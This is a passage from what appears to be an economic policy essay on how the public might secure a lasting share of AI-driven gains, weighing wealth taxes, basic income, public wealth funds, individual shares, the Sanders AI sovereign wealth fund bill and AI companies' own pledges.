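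The published findings of the AP Voter Poll, a survey of people who voted, show the vote by age and income but don't include voters' reasons. Most voters under 30 supported the tax, and about seven in ten of those aged 65 and over opposed it. The gap between income groups was smaller, with about half of voters in households with incomes under $100,000 supporting the tax and about six in ten with higher incomes opposing it. The campaign about retirement savings may explain the strong opposition among older voters, but they may also dislike new taxes for other reasons.

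Proposition 42 received 5.61 million "yes" votes, only about 176,000 fewer than the "no" votes on Proposition 40. If most opponents of the tax had objected only to its details, many of them would probably have voted against a permanent ban on all such taxes. The totals suggest that few did, but they cannot show how individuals voted on both measures, and some people may have supported the ban only to protect their pensions.

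### Newsom's federal alternative

Newsom did support taxing the rich at the federal level, calling for a minimum tax on people with a net worth above $100 million. Americans owe federal tax wherever they live, and Boll and colleagues agree that mobility is largely not a problem for such a tax.

A national tax could also be much heavier. President Biden's 2025 budget proposed a minimum tax of 25 per cent on the income and unsold gains of people worth more than $100 million. Boll and colleagues estimate that the very richest now pay 0.6 per cent of their income and unsold gains in tax, so they would owe another 24.4 per cent. Since unsold gains make up about 80 per cent of their wealth, the tax would initially take about 20 per cent of their wealth, four times as much as the California tax.

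But only Congress can pass a federal tax, and a governor who supports one does not have to collect it or deal with the consequences. Owners who could not avoid it by moving would again have to rely on voice. Californian billionaires and their allies raised $333 million to fight a tax that might have taken $30 billion to $100 billion. They would have reason to spend far more to stop a nationwide tax four times as heavy.

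## Can a share of the gains be secured in advance?

If Congress passed a national tax on the largest fortunes, a later Congress could repeal it. People who expect AI to weaken their bargaining position need payments that will continue once owners and rulers no longer have to listen to them. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) studied a similar problem in the history of voting rights.

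### Promises made during unrest

In their model, a rich elite sets taxes and a poor majority can revolt. A revolt disrupts production, so people lose less by revolting in a recession, when their incomes are already low. The elite can prevent a revolt during a recession with transfers, but it has no reason to keep paying once the economy recovers. The poor can foresee this, so a promise of permanent transfers runs into the commitment problem, because the elite will have the power to break it. Giving everyone the vote solves the problem by letting the majority set the tax in good years as well as bad ones.

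Suppose people value a payment next year at nine tenths of the same payment today. A payment of 1 every year, starting now, is then worth 10. A revolution would bring the poor an extra 6 a year, worth 60. In a normal year the disruption would cost them 70, so they would not revolt. In a recession it would cost them only 20. The elite can transfer at most 5 a year, because a heavier tax would shrink the economy too much. Each year has a one in five chance of being a recession.

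| The poor's options in a recession | What they expect to get | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Trust a promise of permanent transfers | 5 now, and 5 in each later recession | 14 |
| Revolt | 6 a year, after losing 20 | 40 |
| Accept the vote | 5 every year, because they set the tax | 50 |

If the poor believed the promise, it would also be worth 50 and they would accept it. Since they don't believe it, the elite has to offer the vote or face a revolution that would take everything it owns.

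The promise fails because recessions are rare. If they came in four years out of five, the promise would be worth 41, and the elite could keep control of taxes. Rulers who are nearly always under threat can make believable promises without holding elections.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that fear of unrest largely explains why Britain, France, Germany and Sweden extended the vote. Von Knebel, as described earlier, doubts this. But the leverage from a strike or a wartime need for soldiers can also be temporary, so the commitment problem would arise there too.

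The vote is not completely secure either. If elections cost the rich 5 a year and a coup in a recession cost them 10, they would recover the cost of the coup within three years. Argentina introduced universal male suffrage in 1912 and had coups against elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976. Acemoglu and Robinson, like Boix, expect democracy to be least stable in very unequal countries.

Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that transferring assets may help, if the transfer is hard to reverse. Land reform and schooling make the poor richer, so voters later want lower taxes and the rich have less reason for a coup. But the rich may stage a coup during the reform, before they lose their land. Acemoglu and Robinson cite the coups in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973. Elites can also hand over some assets to avoid giving people the vote, and AI companies might offer shares for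 a similar reason.

### Trading leverage for assets

Workers may never regain the leverage they lose to AI, whereas the leverage people gain in a recession will return with later recessions. Workers would therefore do better to bargain for a lasting share of the gains while they still have leverage.

Suppose that for the next ten years workers could win 5 a year by threatening to strike, and nothing after that. At the same discount rate, that income is worth about 33 today. Owners would not pay more than 33 to end the threat, but they might hand over shares worth that much, which would pay about 3.3 a year forever. Bargaining early moves some of the workers' income to the years when they, or their children, will have no leverage, without making them richer overall.

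The shares might also be worth far more than 33 if AI succeeds. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* reports Korinek and Lockwood's argument that wide ownership of shares in AI companies would work as insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares lose value but people keep their wages. If AI replaces workers, the shares should gain value as wages fall.

### Five ways to share, ranked

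Trammell and Ho order the main proposals by how much control each gives people over the capital that produces the income. The table applies this order to the risks that a company will leave and that those in power will stop paying.

| Scheme | What people have | If the company moves abroad | If those in power want to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving by choice | Nothing they can enforce | Payments depend on the donor | The donor stops |
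| Basic income | A payment set by law | The tax behind it may shrink | Lawmakers cut the payment |
| Public wealth fund | Shares, held by the state | The fund still receives dividends | Lawmakers spend the money on something else or sell the shares |
| Individual shares | Shares in their own names | They still receive dividends | The state must take from millions of owners |
| Individual control of equipment | Machines they can switch off | The switch works only while nobody removes it | Rulers must disable the switches or replace the machines |

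In theory, a basic income paid for by a tax on capital can give people the same income as shares would. *Redistributive Policies* predicts that the two will differ in practice, because owners can move capital abroad, hide it, or lobby for the payment to grow more slowly than their profits. If capital income rises from 100 to 1,000, a payment fixed by law at 10 falls from a tenth of that income to a hundredth, while the income of people who own a tenth of the shares rises from 10 to 100 without any new law.

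A public fund can invest in private companies that small savers cannot buy into, and it can vote all its shares together. Trammell and Ho think a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more say over companies than owning shares individually would. But politicians control what a public fund pays out, and Alaska's legislators cut the payments from their state's fund when oil revenue fell.

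Individual shares are harder to take away, but people can sell them. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs for cash, and a small group of businessmen soon controlled many of the most valuable companies. *Redistributive Policies* therefore recommends that nobody be able to sell or accumulate such holdings.

A government could instead give people cash and let them buy shares if they wanted. Trammell and Ho reply that people used to living on wages might save too little. They also argue that widespread ownership could protect everyone from a few very rich owners, much as the American Founders argued that widespread gun ownership would protect people from the state.

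Their most extreme scheme would give each citizen some valuable equipment, fitted with a device to direct it, shut it down or even destroy it. Citizens could then halt production, as workers now can by striking. Trammell and Ho use the scheme to illustrate a principle and warn that a badly designed version would carry immense risks. A criminal who stole enough of the devices could hold a country to ransom. Citizens' leverage would also depend on how fast owners could replace the machines. If citizens controlled a tenth of output and owners could replace it within a month, a shutdown would reduce a year's output by less than 1 per cent.

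### Why shareholders get paid wherever a company goes

Suppose a company earns 100 a year. One government taxes its profits at 25 per cent, and another has no such tax but owns 25 per cent of the shares. If the company moves its headquarters and its profits to a country with no profits tax, the first government's revenue falls from 25 to 0, because a government can mostly tax only what happens within its borders. The second government still receives 25 if the company pays out all its profits, because its shares give it a claim on the company itself, wherever the company is based.

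Company law generally requires directors to pay the same dividend on every share of the same class, so the founders cannot pay themselves a dividend without also paying the public. They may instead try to take money out by awarding themselves large salaries, selling the company's best models cheaply to another firm they own, or issuing themselves new shares. If a fund holds 50 of a company's 100 shares and the company issues another 100 to its founders at a token price, the fund's stake falls to 25 per cent. A company that reinvests all its profits can also go for years without paying a dividend, as many technology companies have.

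Shareholders depend on a state too. A share is an entry in a register, and it is worth something only if courts will enforce it. If a company reorganised in a new country, that country's courts would decide whether the old shareholders still owned anything. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, although nobody disputed who owned them. Foreign oil companies also had legal title to the assets they lost in the 1970s.

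A government that no longer needed its citizens could cancel their shares or tax the dividends at 100 per cent. Its richest supporters might object, since their own wealth also depends on courts protecting shareholders. Their objections would protect ordinary shares better than special ones. A law could easily target shares that only a public fund may hold, but it would be harder to target shares identical to the ones these supporters own. Rules against selling citizens' shares would make them easier to target.

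### Half of the largest AI companies

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious plan, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June 2026. It would require companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI to pay a one-time tax in new shares, giving a public fund half of every class of their stock. Sales of chips, data centres, advanced robots and the largest models would all count toward the threshold. Companies such as Google would have to split off their AI business within 90 days.

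Sen. Bernie Sanders wants the public to have both income and power. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* argues that the public should have income because "the foundation of AI is based on the collective knowledge of humanity", and power because Americans must be able to slow AI down.

With half of the votes, the fund could block any decision that needs a majority of shareholders, and it could pass a proposal by persuading a few other shareholders. A founder with 52 of a company's 100 votes would then have 52 of 200, or 26 per cent, and would lose control. A commission of seven people would vote the fund's shares and choose its directors. The president would nominate the commissioners from lists drawn up by the leaders of the Senate and the House, and the Senate would confirm them.

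Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that paying out 5 per cent a year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of about 342 million people. But payments of that size would leave none of the year's payout for health care, education or housing, which the bill also lists as purposes.

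The source of the $350 billion is less clear. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends but acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable. Private shareholders would receive as much as the fund, so the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in dividends. The S&P 500 index of large American firms paid about $630 billion in 2024. If AI companies paid dividends of 1 per cent of their value, each American would get about $205.

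Congress would also have to approve the payments. The bill authorises lawmakers to spend 5 per cent of the fund each year but doesn't require them to, so they could vote for less. The bill would make the public's ownership fairly secure but leave the payments as open to cuts as Alaska's.

The drafters tried to stop companies from moving abroad before giving the fund its shares. If a foreign company took over an American AI company but the old shareholders owned more than half of the combined company, the United States would still treat it as American. The same would apply if its managers mostly worked in the United States and it did at least a quarter of its business there, by any of several measures. There is an exception for a group with substantial business in its new home country. A company that had already built a large operation in Abu Dhabi might be able to use it, although the Treasury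 could tighten the test. A company that left after issuing the shares would not get them back. If it later issued more, even to its own staff, it would have to give the fund the same number.

The bill had one sponsor and went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Roll Call thought it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional.

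### Shares that companies would choose to give

President Trump has also talked about public stakes in AI companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman first suggested the idea to him in early 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The talks have centred on companies voluntarily giving shares to the government, which might pass the returns on to households. In June 2026 Trump told reporters that under such a plan "the American public essentially becomes a partner". He has since predicted that the public "will become very rich" (Zuckerman 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*).

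His officials reportedly disagreed about who should hold the shares. According to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, while commerce secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. These proposals correspond to individual shares and a public fund in Trammell and Ho's ranking. Bessent's plan would give politicians less control over the shares, but it would leave out most adults, and the children could sell their shares when they grew up.

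The White House had published no details by July, according to the Congressional Research Service. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes in AI* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the money would go into the general budget or a separate fund. In October, Mueller's *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (2026) described progressives planning how they might use the government's existing stakes in private companies after the 2028 election. Any shares that AI companies gave the government under Trump would likewise come under his successors' control, and they might want to use the voting rights.

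The size of the stake matters much more than its form. The table assumes each holding pays out 5 per cent of its value a year. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example in the last row.

| Public stake | Total value | Value per American | Yearly payment per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the companies in the Sanders bill | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $1,020 |
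| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | $2,050 | $102 |
| 2% of one company worth $3 trillion | $60 billion | $175 | $9 |

In *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund to give every citizen, including people who own no investments, "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". OpenAI has also suggested raising more tax from capital gains, corporate income and the returns on AI, according to *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026).

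Sanders met Altman, but they remained far apart on the size of the stake, according to the Associated Press (2026). Sanders suspects that people like Altman and Trump would offer 5 per cent of profits to "buy off the public". Roll Call reports that he also wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no", which it would not get from a fund holding a few per cent of the shares. Acemoglu and Robinson describe a similar case, in which an elite hands over some of its assets but keeps control of decisions.

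Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers taxes. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that "fast economic growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity". He suggested funding a basic income through taxes on relevant companies or higher taxes on capital gains, and mentioned individual capital accounts as another option. In 2025 he said that the answer would "involve taxes on people like me".

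Amodei thinks long-term income support would probably be necessary if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour on a large scale. But by then, the people who needed the support would have lost much of their leverage. Congress could pass the tax now and have it start automatically if, for example, labour's share of income fell below a set level. Opponents would then have to repeal a law to stop the payments, rather than just block a new one.

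### When the state owns part of what it regulates

Axios observes that a stake would give the government a financial incentive to help AI companies grow. Under the Sanders bill, that incentive would be very large. If the fund's half of the companies is worth $7 trillion, a safety rule that cut their value by 5 per cent would cost the fund $350 billion, as much as a full year of payments. Voters who received those payments might oppose the rule as strongly as the companies did.

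Sanders's drafters anticipated part of this problem. The commission would have to promote public safety, fair competition and worker welfare, and its directors could put these goals ahead of profit. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies or have worked for one in the previous two years. But the more profit the directors gave up, the less the fund could pay out, and a president who cared mainly about the payments could choose the more business-friendly names from each list. Owning shares can also give a government more power than the public would want it to have. In China, for example, the government's venture investments in AI often come with a right to take part in decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service.

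The American Action Forum argues that a government with shares in the dominant AI companies would tend to protect them from competitors. This would be a reasonable way to protect the shares' value, and Sanders's rule against coordinating rival companies would not prevent it. A newcomer that took a tenth of the market from companies in the fund would reduce the public's income until the newcomer was large enough to owe shares itself.

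Opponents also predict that investment would fall. R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* predicts that the bill would deter innovation and help China take the lead in AI. A tax on past investments cannot undo them, but the Sanders bill would also apply to new companies and new shares. Suppose a company worth 1,000, half of it owned by the fund, sells new shares for 100. It must give the fund the same number of shares for free. If the new money adds 100 to the company's value, the existing private owners' holdings fall from 500 to 450. Those owners break even only if the new money adds 200.

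A company could avoid that loss by borrowing, because lenders do not receive shares, or by reinvesting its profits. The bill would therefore do most harm to young companies that have no profits and cannot easily borrow. Investors in a start-up would also know that they would lose half their stake if its sales passed $200 million. A smaller levy would discourage investors less. So would a rule that let companies sell new shares without giving any more to the fund, although founders could then dilute the public's stake by issuing new shares.

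Voluntary stakes discourage investment less, but companies may expect something in return. Zuckerman suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty making a profit. Quartz reports that some critics see the Trump administration's version as "a bailout dressed up in the language of populism".

A company could easily profit from giving the government a small stake. Suppose a company worth 1,000 gives the government 2 per cent of its shares, worth 20, and faces a possible rule that would cost it 100. If having the government as a shareholder makes the rule 25 percentage points less likely, the company saves 25 on average, which is more than it gave away. The public gains 20 in shares but loses some of the protection the rule would have given it. The Sanders bill would stop the fund from rescuing failing AI companies,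 though Congress could still rescue them with other money.

### What the companies' own promises bind them to

Neither OpenAI's plan nor Amodei's essay commits either company to hand over anything. Both recommend government policies, and the companies would remain free to lobby against a particular tax or size of stake. Sanders told reporters that companies' ability to spend money against their political opponents gets in the way of talks with AI executives.

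Some of the owners have promised to give away most of their wealth. Altman signed the Giving Pledge in 2024, which its organisers describe as a moral commitment and not a legal contract. Amodei has written that all of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. These promises could redistribute a great deal of money, but the donors would choose who received it, and the public could not sue if they changed their minds.

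OpenAI once went further and wrote a cap on investors' returns into its legal structure. From 2019, its earliest investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and returns above the cap were to go to the non-profit that controlled the company. The cap would have mattered only if OpenAI became enormously profitable, which is the case that worries people most.

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the change after obtaining some conditions. If OpenAI is moderately successful, the foundation may do better with the shares than under the cap, because the shares gain value from the start. If the gains are enormous, investors will keep money that would have gone to the non-profit. As a shareholder, the foundation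 will receive dividends wherever OpenAI moves, but its directors decide how to spend them. Most of those directors also sat on the company's board when the change took effect.

A promise is harder to break if it is a contract with someone outside the company who can sue. Mark Zuckerberg made this kind of promise to Meta. In 2020, researchers at Oxford proposed that AI companies sign a "windfall clause", a binding promise to give away part of any profits above a very high level. The clause would cost little to sign early. A company that saw a one in fifty chance of earning 10,000 would give up 100 on average by promising half of it. Once the company was sure of the profit, the same promise would cost 5,000.
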